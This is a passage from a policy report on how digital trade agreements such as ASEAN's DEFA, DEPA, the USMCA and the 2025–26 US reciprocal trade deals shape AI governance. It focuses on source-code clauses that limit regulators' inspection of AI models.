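DEFA enters into force 180 days after the signing (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*; Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). That is 13 May 2027. The 2019 agreement took almost three years to enter into force, from January 2019 to December 2021, so a fixed date could save a lot of time.

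The agreement could be in force in May 2027 without applying fully to every member. The same Philippine official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it, and approval procedures differ from country to country. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, may need more time to take part, according to *ASEAN expected to sign DEFA in 2026*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade.

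The agreement also lets members move at different speeds. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said after the signing that countries that are ready can start a specific initiative and others can join later, so that progress does not depend on "the slowest member". For example, he said, several countries could make it easier to send data across borders in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Cepeda reported that the first projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but AI was not among the examples.

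Members could use the same flexibility for AI governance. For example, Singapore and Malaysia could agree on how to test chatbots that give medical advice and accept each other's results. Thailand could join after training its own evaluators. Nothing in the public summaries suggests that any members plan this. A country that prefers not to supervise AI could also stay out of every such project without breaking the agreement.

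### How a clause spreads

DEFA repeats within one treaty a process that governments have been following across several. As supporters of experimentation describe it, a few states first agree on a clause that most countries would not yet accept. Other states then join the agreement or copy the clause, and later negotiators decide whether to strengthen it, leave it unchanged or drop it. DEPA has been through the whole process, with different results for different clauses.

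DEPA's founders, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, are small, open economies that already had trade agreements with one another, which made it easy for them to experiment. Trying out a rule on AI took almost no effort, because the article requires so little of governments. But since no government had to change its behaviour, the trial can't show much about whether the rule works.

DEPA's design made the next step easier. The agreement has 16 modules, most on a single subject, such as data, digital identity or small businesses. Module 8, on emerging trends and technologies, covers AI. Negotiators of other agreements can copy that module, or a single article from it, without accepting DEPA's rules on data.

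Joining DEPA is harder than copying it. A state must accede to the whole agreement rather than a single module, show that its laws and practices meet the agreement's standards, and get the consent of every existing party. By January 2026, more than five years after the signing, South Korea was still the only country to have joined the three founders. Peru was close to joining, and China and Canada were applicants.

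Copying has been much faster. Within two years of DEPA, Singapore had agreed AI articles with Australia and the UK. Companies also help spread the wording. In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, sent ASEAN's negotiators suggestions for DEFA's draft text, drawing on DEPA and the trans-Pacific agreement, although the EU itself has shown little interest in putting AI rules into its trade agreements.

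How a clause develops after it spreads depends on its subject. The 2024 protocol opened DEPA's rule on data flows to dispute settlement, which looks like the process working as supporters hope. However, the parties to DEPA already had a tested, binding version of the rule to return to, in the trans-Pacific agreement that the three founders had all signed in 2018.

No such version exists for AI. The "shall cooperate" wording in the Australia–Singapore agreement comes closest to a firmer commitment so far. South Korea accepted DEPA's AI article when it joined, but its digital trade agreement with the EU has no AI provision. If JETRO's forecast is right, DEFA will extend AI provisions across a region without making them firmer.

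It is also hard to call any of this experimentation, because a policy experiment normally requires someone to measure the result and compare it with results elsewhere. DEPA's parties report to a joint committee on their progress in implementing the agreement, but nobody is required to assess whether the AI article made AI systems safer. Negotiators may copy a clause because it worked, or because it was already drafted and nobody objected to it. The spread of soft AI articles is therefore good evidence that governments find them acceptable, but weak evidence that they do any good.

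The choice of participants also limits what a trial can test. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore all issue electronic invoices, so they could learn a great deal from each other about invoicing, but they could learn much less about supervising frontier AI developers, because the leading ones are in the United States and China. A small group can develop a good method for auditing hiring software, but it could test a rule on pausing the training of a dangerous model only if companies in a member country train such models.

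### Rule-makers and rule-takers

Two studies have traced the spread of digital trade rules by recording which subjects each agreement covers and how firmly. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, which compared 12 agreements from 2019 to 2023, concluded that Singapore played the leading role. A "norm entrepreneur" is a state that promotes a new standard and persuades others to adopt it.

Singapore's influence is plausible, but coding treaty texts can overstate it. Singapore signs more of these agreements than almost anyone else, so a new clause has many chances to appear first in one of its treaties, and the final text doesn't show which side proposed it. The finding is more secure for AI, because Singapore's own AI governance framework predates all four early AI articles.

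Khorana and Mahate's index of 16 agreements measures whether countries' rules are becoming more alike. Coverage converged faster than legal depth, so two countries may both have a treaty article on AI while only one has promised anything specific.

DEFA fits this pattern well, at least on the public evidence. In 2020, AI appeared in treaties between a handful of governments. Six years later it is in a regional agreement, but no official has described a duty on AI that goes beyond cooperation. An index of this kind would show a large gain in coverage and perhaps none in depth.

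It is harder to say whether DEFA also fits their picture of a few states writing templates for the rest. ASEAN decides by consensus, so Laos had the same formal power as Singapore to refuse a clause on AI. It would have had much less in a bilateral negotiation or as an applicant to DEPA. But a government without AI specialists may accept a clause because it cannot easily judge the consequences or draft an alternative. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* found that only six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies. The others had to negotiate without a settled position.

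### Unequal bargaining power

EngageMedia makes the objection most forcefully. In its account, Singapore and its business allies wanted an open digital market, while Indonesia and Vietnam defended rules that keep some data on local servers. It warns that poorer members such as Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar could become permanently dependent on the richer ones. On AI, it says technology hubs favour letting companies test their own systems with tools such as Singapore's AI Verify, while developing members want governments to have the power to inspect systems and access source code.

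The group campaigns on digital rights and does not document the negotiating positions in detail, so its account is better read as an argument than as a record of the talks. It does identify a real risk for AI oversight. If a regional rule on source code is binding and the AI provisions are soft, a country that joins late could lose powers it has not yet learned to use and receive only an offer of cooperation in return. Secrecy adds to this risk because legislators and regulators in the weaker states had little outside analysis of the text to rely on while their governments negotiated.

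The flexible timetable partly resolves this objection, because a member can wait until it has the staff and laws to take part in a project. But the countries that go first will choose the technical standards and testing tools, and by the time a slower member joins, changing the standard may be expensive for everyone else. Singapore will also have extra influence over which projects start first because it takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027, the year DEFA comes into force.

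ASEAN offers its poorer members growth in return. ASEAN's officials cite studies that put the region's digital economy at about 1 trillion US dollars by 2030 on current trends, and up to 2 trillion if members implement DEFA successfully. These figures look optimistic. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company, which Cepeda cites, projects 368 billion dollars for 2026 and expects the total to pass 1 trillion only by 2035. Reaching 2 trillion by 2030 from that starting point would take growth of about 53 per cent a year:

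(2,000 ÷ 368)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.53

The studies may define the digital economy differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a government that accepted a clause it disliked to get this growth may have made a worse bargain than it expected.

### Fragmentation

Many small agreements can also produce many different rules. Vietnam, for example, belongs to the trans-Pacific agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership and now DEFA. The first two already treat restrictions on data flows differently. The trans-Pacific agreement lets a panel examine whether a restriction is really needed for a public purpose, while the regional partnership largely leaves that decision to the government. A company that sends data between Vietnam and Singapore may have to consider both treaties and whatever DEFA provides.

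Supporters of DEFA reply that a regional agreement reduces this clutter. Connecting every pair of countries by separate treaties would take 45 agreements for ten countries and 55 for eleven. DEFA does it with one, which also replaces the 2019 agreement. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, published by Vietnam's chamber of commerce and industry (VCCI), predicts lower compliance costs once the members have ratified and implemented DEFA. But the older trade agreements and the members' bilateral ones remain in place. Some members have also accepted clauses in their trade agreements with the United States that affect which digital agreements they can make with other countries.

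The fragmentation objection is weak for AI at present, but it would grow stronger if AI articles became binding, as their supporters want. The current articles are soft, which makes them ineffective but easy to combine. Two articles that both encourage governments to consider recognised principles hardly ever conflict, because a government can comply with both by doing the same thing. If binding rules in two treaties required developers to use different safety tests, a company might have to run both, and a regulator might break a promise to one partner by accepting another's results.

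A small group that wants firmer rules could lower this risk by referring to an international standard instead of writing its own. The body that writes the standard would then decide much of what the rules require. The group would also give up some freedom to experiment, which was the main reason for starting in a small group.

### The WTO route

A single set of global rules would avoid most of this fragmentation, and governments have tried to write one for digital trade. In January 2019, 76 WTO members announced that they would negotiate on electronic commerce. They produced a text in July 2024, after five and a half years, while ASEAN needed 32 months for DEFA. The United States had dropped its support for rules on data flows and source code in October 2023. The text has no rules on either subject and no article on AI, and the United States did not endorse it.

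The agreement then stalled. Its supporters want to add it to the WTO's rules as an agreement that binds only those who join. This requires the consent of all WTO members, including those that would take on no duties. India is among the countries that have opposed it, arguing that groups of members should not bring new subjects into the WTO without a mandate from the whole membership. Supporters of small-group experiments regard this veto as the reason to work elsewhere, but it may be the only strong leverage available to a developing country with little influence over the drafting. An applicant to DEPA has no equivalent, since it can only accept the standards or stay out.

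The WTO has also lost its rule against customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include downloaded software. Members agreed to the rule in 1998, but it was temporary and ministers had to keep renewing it. They extended it in Abu Dhabi in 2024, but it lapsed in March 2026.

This allowed a government to impose tariffs on digital products from any country to which it had made no separate promise, though it did not create any tariffs by itself. Many governments have made binding promises of this kind in FTAs and DEAs, as Sisto and van der Marel's count showed, and the rule still applies between those partners. This is the best argument for spreading rules through small agreements, because a failure at the WTO does not undo what smaller groups have already agreed. However, traders in countries with few agreements lose protection that they used to have automatically.

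Governments had decades of practice with the ban on customs duties, and they can comply by leaving a tariff at zero. AI governance requires them to do something new and often expensive, so neither route leads quickly to firm global rules. OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration from DEFA to the WTO* models regional integration through DEFA and then the effects of deeper integration more widely, which assumes that countries can build on the regional step. For frontier AI, that would require the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the WTO, where AI rules have made the least progress, but neither is a party to DEPA or DEFA.

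## Source-code clauses: a binding rule that can limit AI oversight

The source-code clause is much firmer than the early AI articles. It forbids governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of allowing it to sell its software. Negotiators designed the clause to protect trade secrets, before governments had begun planning to inspect AI models.

### Three versions of the clause

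The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), signed in 2016, was the first US trade agreement with such a clause, according to National Law Review's *TPP's Electronic Commerce Chapter*. Jones credits the United States with originating the clause, but the Software Freedom Law Center, in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), guessed that it came from Japan, because a leaked draft from another negotiation attributed similar wording to the Japanese government. The United States left the TPP, but the remaining countries kept the clause in the agreement that replaced it.

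Article 14.17 of the TPP bans governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The treaty defines neither term. The article doesn't mention algorithms. A government may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but the article gives the government no right to see the code.

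The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), concluded in 2018, widened both the ban and the exceptions. Article 19.16, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), drops the limits on mass-market software and critical infrastructure. It also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code" (under the chapter, a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result). The wider exceptions let regulators and courts require a company to make its code available to the regulator for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but they must protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

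The UK–Singapore DEA keeps the USMCA's ban and its wording on algorithms but has a broader exception. Article 8.61-K, in the UK government's *Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), omits the word "specific" and adds monitoring compliance with codes of conduct and other standards as a permitted purpose. It also lets designated conformity assessment bodies, which check products against legal requirements, demand source code.

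All three treaties exclude government procurement from these rules, so a government that buys an AI system can ask for its code in the contract. Some newer agreements have no binding source-code clause, and ERIA lists DEPA among them.

### Inspecting a frontier model before it goes on sale

Suppose a regulator wants to inspect a frontier model's training code and its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, before the developer may sell the model. The treaties give different answers on the training code:

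| Treaty | Routine inspection of every model before sale | Investigation of one model | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Forbidden for mass-market software | No express right of access | No express right of access |
| USMCA | Probably forbidden | Allowed | No express right of access |
| UK–Singapore DEA | Allowed, to check compliance with a standard | Allowed | Designated bodies only |

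Each clause protects only software owned by a person or company of another party. The TPP text could apply, for example, when a Japanese regulator wants to examine a Canadian developer's AI model. A chatbot for the general public would probably count as mass-market software, while a model built for one bank probably would not. If the model is mass-market, Japan cannot make access to its training code a condition of sale. Japan could order the developer to change the code, but would have to do so without reading the code.

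The Software Freedom Law Center read the TPP more generously. It thought the exceptions allowed disclosure needed to comply with regulations, and were so broad that they effectively nullified the rule. But the exception it relied on mentions only modification, and Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that it does not let governments require access.

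A Canadian law requiring every developer to submit its training code before sale would conflict with the USMCA's ban. But if early tests suggested that an American developer's model could help someone make a pathogen, Canada could open an investigation into that model and demand the code. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The group also says that the exception for investigations allows redress only after documented harm.

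That last claim goes further than the text. The exception also covers inspections and examinations, and neither word implies that harm has already happened. Canada could argue that reviewing one named model before sale is a "specific inspection". The argument would be weaker if Canada routinely inspected every model, because that would leave almost nothing of the ban. No panel has settled the point. ICPA, a trade compliance association, had found no completed panel report on the digital trade chapter by October 2026 (*USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, 2026).

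A Singaporean regulator inspecting a British model would be in a much better position. Singapore could adopt a safety standard for frontier models and demand training code to monitor compliance. It could also leave this work to a designated assessment body. Jones noted that this wording allows screening before a product reaches the market. Encrypted files would still be an obstacle, because a separate article restricts demands for cryptographic keys, and its exception covers regulators and courts but not conformity assessment bodies.

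A government whose demand for source code breaches one of these clauses could invoke the treaty's general exceptions, which usually follow those in GATS. They cover measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health, among other aims. A demand for the code of a model that could help kill large numbers of people would seem to qualify. But the government would have to show that it needed the code, and the developer's government could reply that testing the model's behaviour would have been enough.

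### Whether weights count as source code

None of the three treaties mentions model weights. ERIA defines source code as human-readable instructions written by programmers. That definition fits training code but not weights, which a training process produces and nobody can read as instructions.

Jones and colleagues were less certain. Computer scientists told them that their field has no settled definition of source code, and that people often call machine learning models "code" because a computer can execute them. They concluded that a clause might reasonably extend to algorithms, training data and datasets. A trained model could also count as an algorithm, since it follows defined steps to a result. However, the USMCA and the UK–Singapore DEA protect algorithms only as expressed in source code, and developers normally store weights in separate files.

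A panel would interpret the words in good faith according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning suggests that the clause does not cover weights, but the purpose suggests that it does, because weights can be among a developer's most valuable secrets. Excluding weights seems the stronger reading, though a developer's government could make a serious case for including them.

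Even if regulators are free to demand a model's weights, they need code to load and run them. The developer could instead run the model on its own computers while inspectors watch. That would let inspectors study the model's internal calculations but would tell them less about how the developer trained it. To learn about training, they need what Jones and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which includes training methods, code, data and internal test results. The clause restricts this access more than it restricts access to weights.

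The brief also warns that "source code" might include application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside software sends requests to a model. If so, the clause could obstruct even black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers. The risk to these tests looks smaller than the risk to code inspections, because a tester can use an API without seeing the code behind it. The brief recommends that the treaty explicitly exclude APIs, which would remove the doubt.

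### The critics' case

Jones sees the clause as part of a wider imbalance. New digital trade rules give AI companies strong protection for source code and free movement of data across borders. Governments have made much less progress on competition, personal data, the ethical use of AI and the exploitative use of algorithms on consumers and workers. The early AI articles support this view, since most of them commit governments only to making an effort and cooperating.

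Jones attributes the imbalance to large technology companies' expertise, lobbying resources and privileged access to trade officials. She cites the €97 million that technology firms reportedly spent each year on lobbying in Brussels. This figure shows the scale of their resources, but the lobbying was aimed at EU legislation, so it is weak evidence about who shaped trade treaties. More direct evidence comes from Britain, where, according to Jones and colleagues, industry representatives regularly commented on digital trade rules through an official advisory body, now disbanded, while other groups had no equivalent.

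The 2024 brief also argues that the clause harms oversight. Developers hesitate to give auditors full access because they fear leaks and bad publicity. Auditors then rely on black-box tests, and a poor audit can make the public trust a system that does not deserve it. The brief concludes that governments will need to make access compulsory, citing Britain's disappointing experience with voluntary promises from AI companies. Source-code clauses limit how far governments can require this access.

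Newer exceptions don't fully satisfy these critics. The UK's digital trade agreement with Ukraine, for example, allows access by regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies. The brief finds several gaps:

- The treaty doesn't define a designated conformity assessment body, so private auditors may not qualify.
- Worker representatives, consumer groups and some local authorities cannot use the exception to assess a system before it enters use.
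- The exception doesn't cover arbitration, mediation or settlement talks.
- It doesn't expressly preserve exceptions in copyright and trade secret law, such as those that allow reverse engineering.

Most of these gaps matter more for hiring software or online platforms than for frontier models, which a government would probably assign to a regulator. The first gap could also affect frontier models, because many regulators will need outside specialists.

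The brief's preferred option is to remove the clause and rely on trade secret rules, amended to leave room for regulation. If governments keep the clause, the brief recommends that they define source code narrowly, allow more kinds of auditor and add a broad exception for AI regulation. The EU's agreement with New Zealand already has a comparable exception for personal data, which lets each side adopt the privacy safeguards it "deems appropriate".

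New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the clause in the trans-Pacific trade agreement did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the clause in the EU–Singapore agreement would limit accountability and could affect EU digital laws.

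### The reply from defenders

Technology companies and their allies say that regulators already have enough room to act. *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American technology industry association CCIA, calls the agreement's digital rules "sufficiently flexible" to accommodate changes in domestic law. It adds that countries outside the USMCA have copied many of these rules, and takes this as a sign of growing consensus. But few of those countries were thinking about AI inspections when they accepted the source-code clause.

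Neha Mishra, a scholar of digital trade law, has made a more independent version of the argument. Jones reports that Mishra thinks the exceptions leave enough space to regulate AI, but expects trade tribunals to struggle to distinguish legitimate rules from protectionist ones. This matters because a cautious regulator may avoid a lawful inspection if its lawyers cannot predict how a panel would judge it.

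Defenders can also point out that much AI oversight doesn't require source code. Under the clause, a government can still demand incident reports, test a model's behaviour and require developers to publish their safety procedures. The clause becomes a problem when a regulator doubts what a developer reports and wants to check for itself.

Their other main argument is that some governments have used disclosure rules to obtain foreign technology. Jones lists China, India, Russia, South Africa and Nigeria among the countries whose rules prompted the clause. WTO law requires governments to provide a remedy after someone reveals a trade secret, but the clause stops a government from demanding the secret in the first place. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, counts this protection among the USMCA's most important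 commitments. CTA, a consumer electronics industry group, also supports keeping it in its *Comments on the USMCA Joint Review*.

Jones and colleagues doubted that the clause offers much protection, because companies cannot normally invoke it themselves and, in 2024, the governments accused of forcing disclosure had not signed treaties containing it. The second point is out of date, because India has since accepted the clause in an agreement with the UK. According to *Navigating Source Code Disclosure Rules in International Trade Agreements*, source-code rules are also an obstacle to China's bid to join the trans-Pacific agreement, so the clause is more than symbolic.

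The UK–Singapore text suggests that protecting source code and overseeing AI are largely compatible. It prevents a government from taking code for a domestic competitor but lets a safety inspector read the code under confidentiality rules. The dispute is therefore mostly about drafting, and older treaties are the main problem because their parties would have to agree to amend them.

### The US reversal of 2023

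The United States did more than any other country to spread the clause. After the TPP, it included similar rules in the USMCA and its 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan, and claimed to have set a "gold standard", as *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* recounts.

In October 2023, however, the US government withdrew its support for rules on source code, data flows, server locations and equal treatment of digital products in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. Jones and colleagues report that the government wanted to preserve its freedom to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The decision did not change existing treaties, so Article 19.16 of the USMCA remained binding.

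The clause has limited American oversight of frontier AI less than this reasoning implies. It protects foreign-owned software, so the United States could always inspect the code of its own developers, who build many of the leading models. But Congress might hesitate to impose a duty on American companies if the clause exempted their Canadian and Mexican competitors. Canada and Mexico gave up more, because most of the frontier models their regulators might want to inspect are foreign.

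Since 2025 the United States has again been negotiating protection for its companies' technology, this time through bilateral agreements. Under a deal signed in October 2025, Malaysia may not compel American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Such a ban could easily extend to source code, even without a separate clause. A deal signed with Cambodia the same day also has provisions on technology transfer.

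The US position on the USMCA clause is less clear. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form, which triggered annual reviews until 2036. The digital trade chapter still applies. ICPA infers that the United States will defend the protection of source code, but it found no published US proposal on the chapter.

Canada may provide the first real test of Article 19.16. Between July and September 2026, its government consulted the public on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious AI incidents and monitoring AI agents. Commentators were already debating whether such measures conflict with it. On their face they do not, since a company can report an incident without handing over code. A conflict would be more likely if Canada demanded code to verify the reports.

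### Agreements of 2025 and 2026

Recent agreements tend to have wider exceptions than the TPP, but they don't all follow the UK–Singapore model. The EU–Singapore digital trade agreement, in force since February 2026, bans forced transfer of source code. ERIA says the agreement lets regulators and competition authorities obtain code before and after a product goes on sale, including for conformity assessments. The agreement doesn't mention algorithms. The new ASEAN agreement also covers source code, but its wording is not public.

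The 2025 UK–India agreement has a broader ban. Under Article 12.15, in the UK government's *Digital Trade*, neither country may require access to source code owned by a company of the other, whether or not access is a condition of sale. The older clauses may have allowed a regulator to demand code from a company already on the market and fine it for refusing, without stopping its sales. The UK–India text closes this possible gap, leaving regulators to rely on its exceptions.

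Those exceptions cover regulators, courts, administrative tribunals and designated conformity assessment bodies. They allow access for investigations, inspections and examinations, but unlike the UK–Singapore text, they don't mention the general monitoring of standards. A footnote protects algorithms embedded in source code but not the same algorithms in other forms, such as a written description. This helps regulators who want technical documentation and supports the view that the clause does not cover model weights.

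*How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) warns that India may lose the power to audit European AI systems before they enter use. In December 2025, two months before the agreement's text appeared, Kushe had co-written an article that called FTAs the best bet for governing AI. Article 9.9 of the agreement allows authorities to demand source code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement or court proceedings, and in some competition cases. Kushe reads these exceptions as applying only once a case is under way, and compares this to looking under the hood "after the smoke is visible".

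Kushe prefers the UK–India text because one of its footnotes mentions "algorithmic accountability". But that footnote applies only to code demanded in connection with an investigation, inspection or similar procedure, so it adds little to the main exception. The text's reference to conformity assessment bodies is probably more useful, because their normal work includes checking products before sale. India could still argue that "inspection" in the EU agreement includes checks before sale, and it can seek clearer wording when that agreement is reviewed after five years.

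### The clauses and the EU AI Act

The EU has signed source-code clauses and also given its regulators legal powers to inspect AI. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a national authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system if it needs the code to check compliance. The authority must give reasons and must first have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, including frontier models. The Commission may request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks.

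Both powers belong to public authorities and apply to particular systems, so they fit the EU–Singapore clause as ERIA describes it and would probably fit even the USMCA's narrow exception if that treaty bound the EU. They would be much harder to reconcile with the TPP text, because it has no general exception for regulators who want to see code.

The AI Act, however, does not provide for the routine inspection in the example. It does not require developers to obtain approval before releasing a general-purpose model. For high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before sale, Annex VII lets the assessor examine the trained model and its parameters, which include the weights, if other methods have failed. It does not give the assessor a similar right to source code. If a trade panel decided that weights were source code, the EU would need an exception covering conformity assessment to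 defend even this power.

These limits are partly due to trade commitments. Jones and colleagues report that the EU narrowed the Act during drafting to keep it consistent with source-code clauses in its trade agreements. They rely on a 2023 article by the news outlet Euractiv, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, based on internal Commission documents. Kristina Irion, a law professor and co-author of the brief, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. According to the article, the change restricted access to source code for both public authorities and external auditors.

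Companies had their own reasons to want narrower powers, so the treaties may not have been the only thing that led lawmakers to give inspectors less access. Still, the episode is good evidence that a binding trade rule can influence AI law before any government brings a complaint.

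## The US reciprocal trade agreements of 2025 and 2026: tariff relief tied to technology commitments

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly all US trading partners, then offered lower rates to governments that made a deal. By August 2026 the United States had concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade". CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists the partners as Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten partners made promises about digital trade. The agreements therefore test whether governments will accept technology rules in return for lower tariffs on unrelated goods such as clothing and furniture.

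### How issue linkage works

Issue linkage trades an unwelcome rule for an unrelated benefit. When that benefit is a lower tariff, its yearly value is roughly

B = (t₀ − t₁) × X

Here t₀ is the tariff on the partner's exports without the agreement, t₁ is the tariff with it, and X is the value of the exports. The partner gains from signing if B is greater than C, the yearly cost of its commitments. The formula is crude because it assumes that exports stay the same whatever the tariff, and it counts the whole saving as the partner's, although American importers pay the tariff at the border and would keep some of the saving.

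After signing, a partner can still weigh the tariff relief against its commitments. If the US tariff it would face without the agreement falls, or the tariff it faces under the agreement rises, the relief shrinks while the commitments stay the same. The partner then has a reason to delay or abandon what it promised, though it may wait before doing either if it expects the relief to return. Rules that both sides want anyway, such as a common format for electronic invoices, don't have this weakness.

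Most FTAs lower the ordinary tariff rate that WTO members already pay. In the reciprocal agreements, the United States raised the rate first and then offered to lower it. Yusof (2026) recounts in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that Trump announced a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysia in April 2025 and lowered it to 19 per cent that August after talks. This left Malaysian exporters better off than under the threatened rate but worse off than before the threat.

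### What Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan promised

In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia promises to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services". Indonesia makes the same promise in the *Indonesia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), and Taiwan's promise is almost identical. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, a post on a trade law blog, finds it unclear what "discriminate" means and whether a discriminatory effect is enough without intent.

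A Malaysian law requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models would apply equally to companies of every nationality but would fall heavily on American ones, which build many of those models. Malaysia could argue that its agreement's clause on digital services does not cover such a law, because the clause omits the words "in law or in fact", which appear in the ban on discriminatory digital services taxes. Malaysia's agreement also has a footnote confirming its right to regulate in the public interest, which the agreements with Indonesia and Taiwan lack.

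The export-control clauses have more to do with dangerous AI. The United States uses export controls, which are rules on who may buy sensitive technology, to keep advanced AI chips from certain buyers, mainly in China. China has challenged the controls at the WTO. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia must bring its rules into line with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from undermining the controls or backfilling, which means supplying customers whom American companies have to refuse. Indonesia must "align with U.S. export controls", without the words "all" and "unilateral". Both countries also agree to help restrict their nationals' dealings with people and companies on US blacklists.

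Each country carries out the main duty through its own regulatory process, so it still has to write the rules itself. The phrase "in force" could mean the controls that existed in October 2025 or any that the United States adopts later. On the second reading, Malaysia has agreed to follow rules it has not seen. A fact sheet from the US Trade Representative (USTR), *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes the commitment more mildly, as "cooperating on export controls". The clause was controversial enough in Malaysia that the trade ministry (MITI) addressed whether it could undermine the country's sovereignty in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Malaysia had already begun to require permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, three months before the signing.

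The United States promised little about technology in return. If it decides a partner is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering its own export controls. The main text of the Malaysian agreement provides neither the predictable access to computing power nor the advance notice of chip controls that Kushe and Mugdha had wanted.

Article 5.1 also covers imports. If the United States restricts imports of a good or service from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timeline for one. Indonesia has a similar duty, but only for a concern that both sides have identified. If the United States banned a Chinese AI service as a security risk, Malaysia could have to ban it too, without assessing the risk itself. This is the closest the agreements come to spreading a rule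 about unsafe AI, although the United States would decide which services were unsafe.

The agreements also affect which digital treaties the partners can make. Before entering a new digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", Malaysia must consult the United States and Indonesia must "communicate" with it. If Taiwan makes such an agreement with a "covered nation", a term in US law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the American side may terminate its own agreement with Taiwan and reimpose the tariff. According to *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, the agreements with Argentina, Ecuador and El Salvador do not address the subject. If China, which has applied to join DEPA, were admitted, Indonesia might have to contact Washington before joining as well.

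The source-code clause in the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements, Article 3.4, bans more than the equivalent clauses in older treaties. Neither country may require American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. The exception for regulators follows the one in the USMCA.

This wording creates a new problem for regulators who want to examine model weights. A developer's unpublished weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge, so the ban covers them even if they are not source code. But the exception for regulators covers only source code and its algorithms. Regulators are therefore better off here if weights count as source code, whereas under the older clauses they are better off if weights do not.

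Malaysia must also admit American goods that comply with applicable US standards without requiring further conformity assessment. A medical scanner containing an AI model could therefore enter Malaysia by meeting US standards alone. The provision covers only goods, so it would not apply to an online chatbot.

### No duties on AI safety

The main texts of the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements do not mention AI or require anyone to test models, report incidents or supervise developers. The nearest provision is on cybersecurity, where Indonesia promises to collaborate with the United States and Malaysia promises to endeavour to do so. CCIA sorts the digital provisions of all ten agreements under headings such as data flows and source code, but has no heading for AI.

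AI safety was tied more closely to trade policy in Britain's case. In September 2025 the United States and Britain announced a separate technology memorandum, which included cooperation between their AI testing institutes. *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the United States suspended the memorandum that December amid disagreements over British trade barriers. When safety cooperation is linked to trade, a dispute over food standards or digital taxes may interrupt work on AI that both sides want.

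The reciprocal agreements are formal and detailed, but they do not provide for a panel to settle disputes. If one side believes the other has broken a promise, it may "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", after consultations where practicable. For the United States, that can mean higher tariffs. Malaysia has the same right, but its market matters much less to the United States than the American market does to Malaysia. Either government may also impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security, so a partner that keeps every promise can still lose its tariff relief.

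The obligations are just as uneven. The main text of the Malaysian agreement uses "Malaysia shall" more than forty times and "the United States shall" three times. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice, or 30 days under the Indonesian agreement.

### The Supreme Court ruling and Indonesia's figures

Indonesia signed its agreement in Washington on 19 February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the tariffs, does not let a president impose tariffs. The Constitution gives that power to Congress. Customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs on 24 February.

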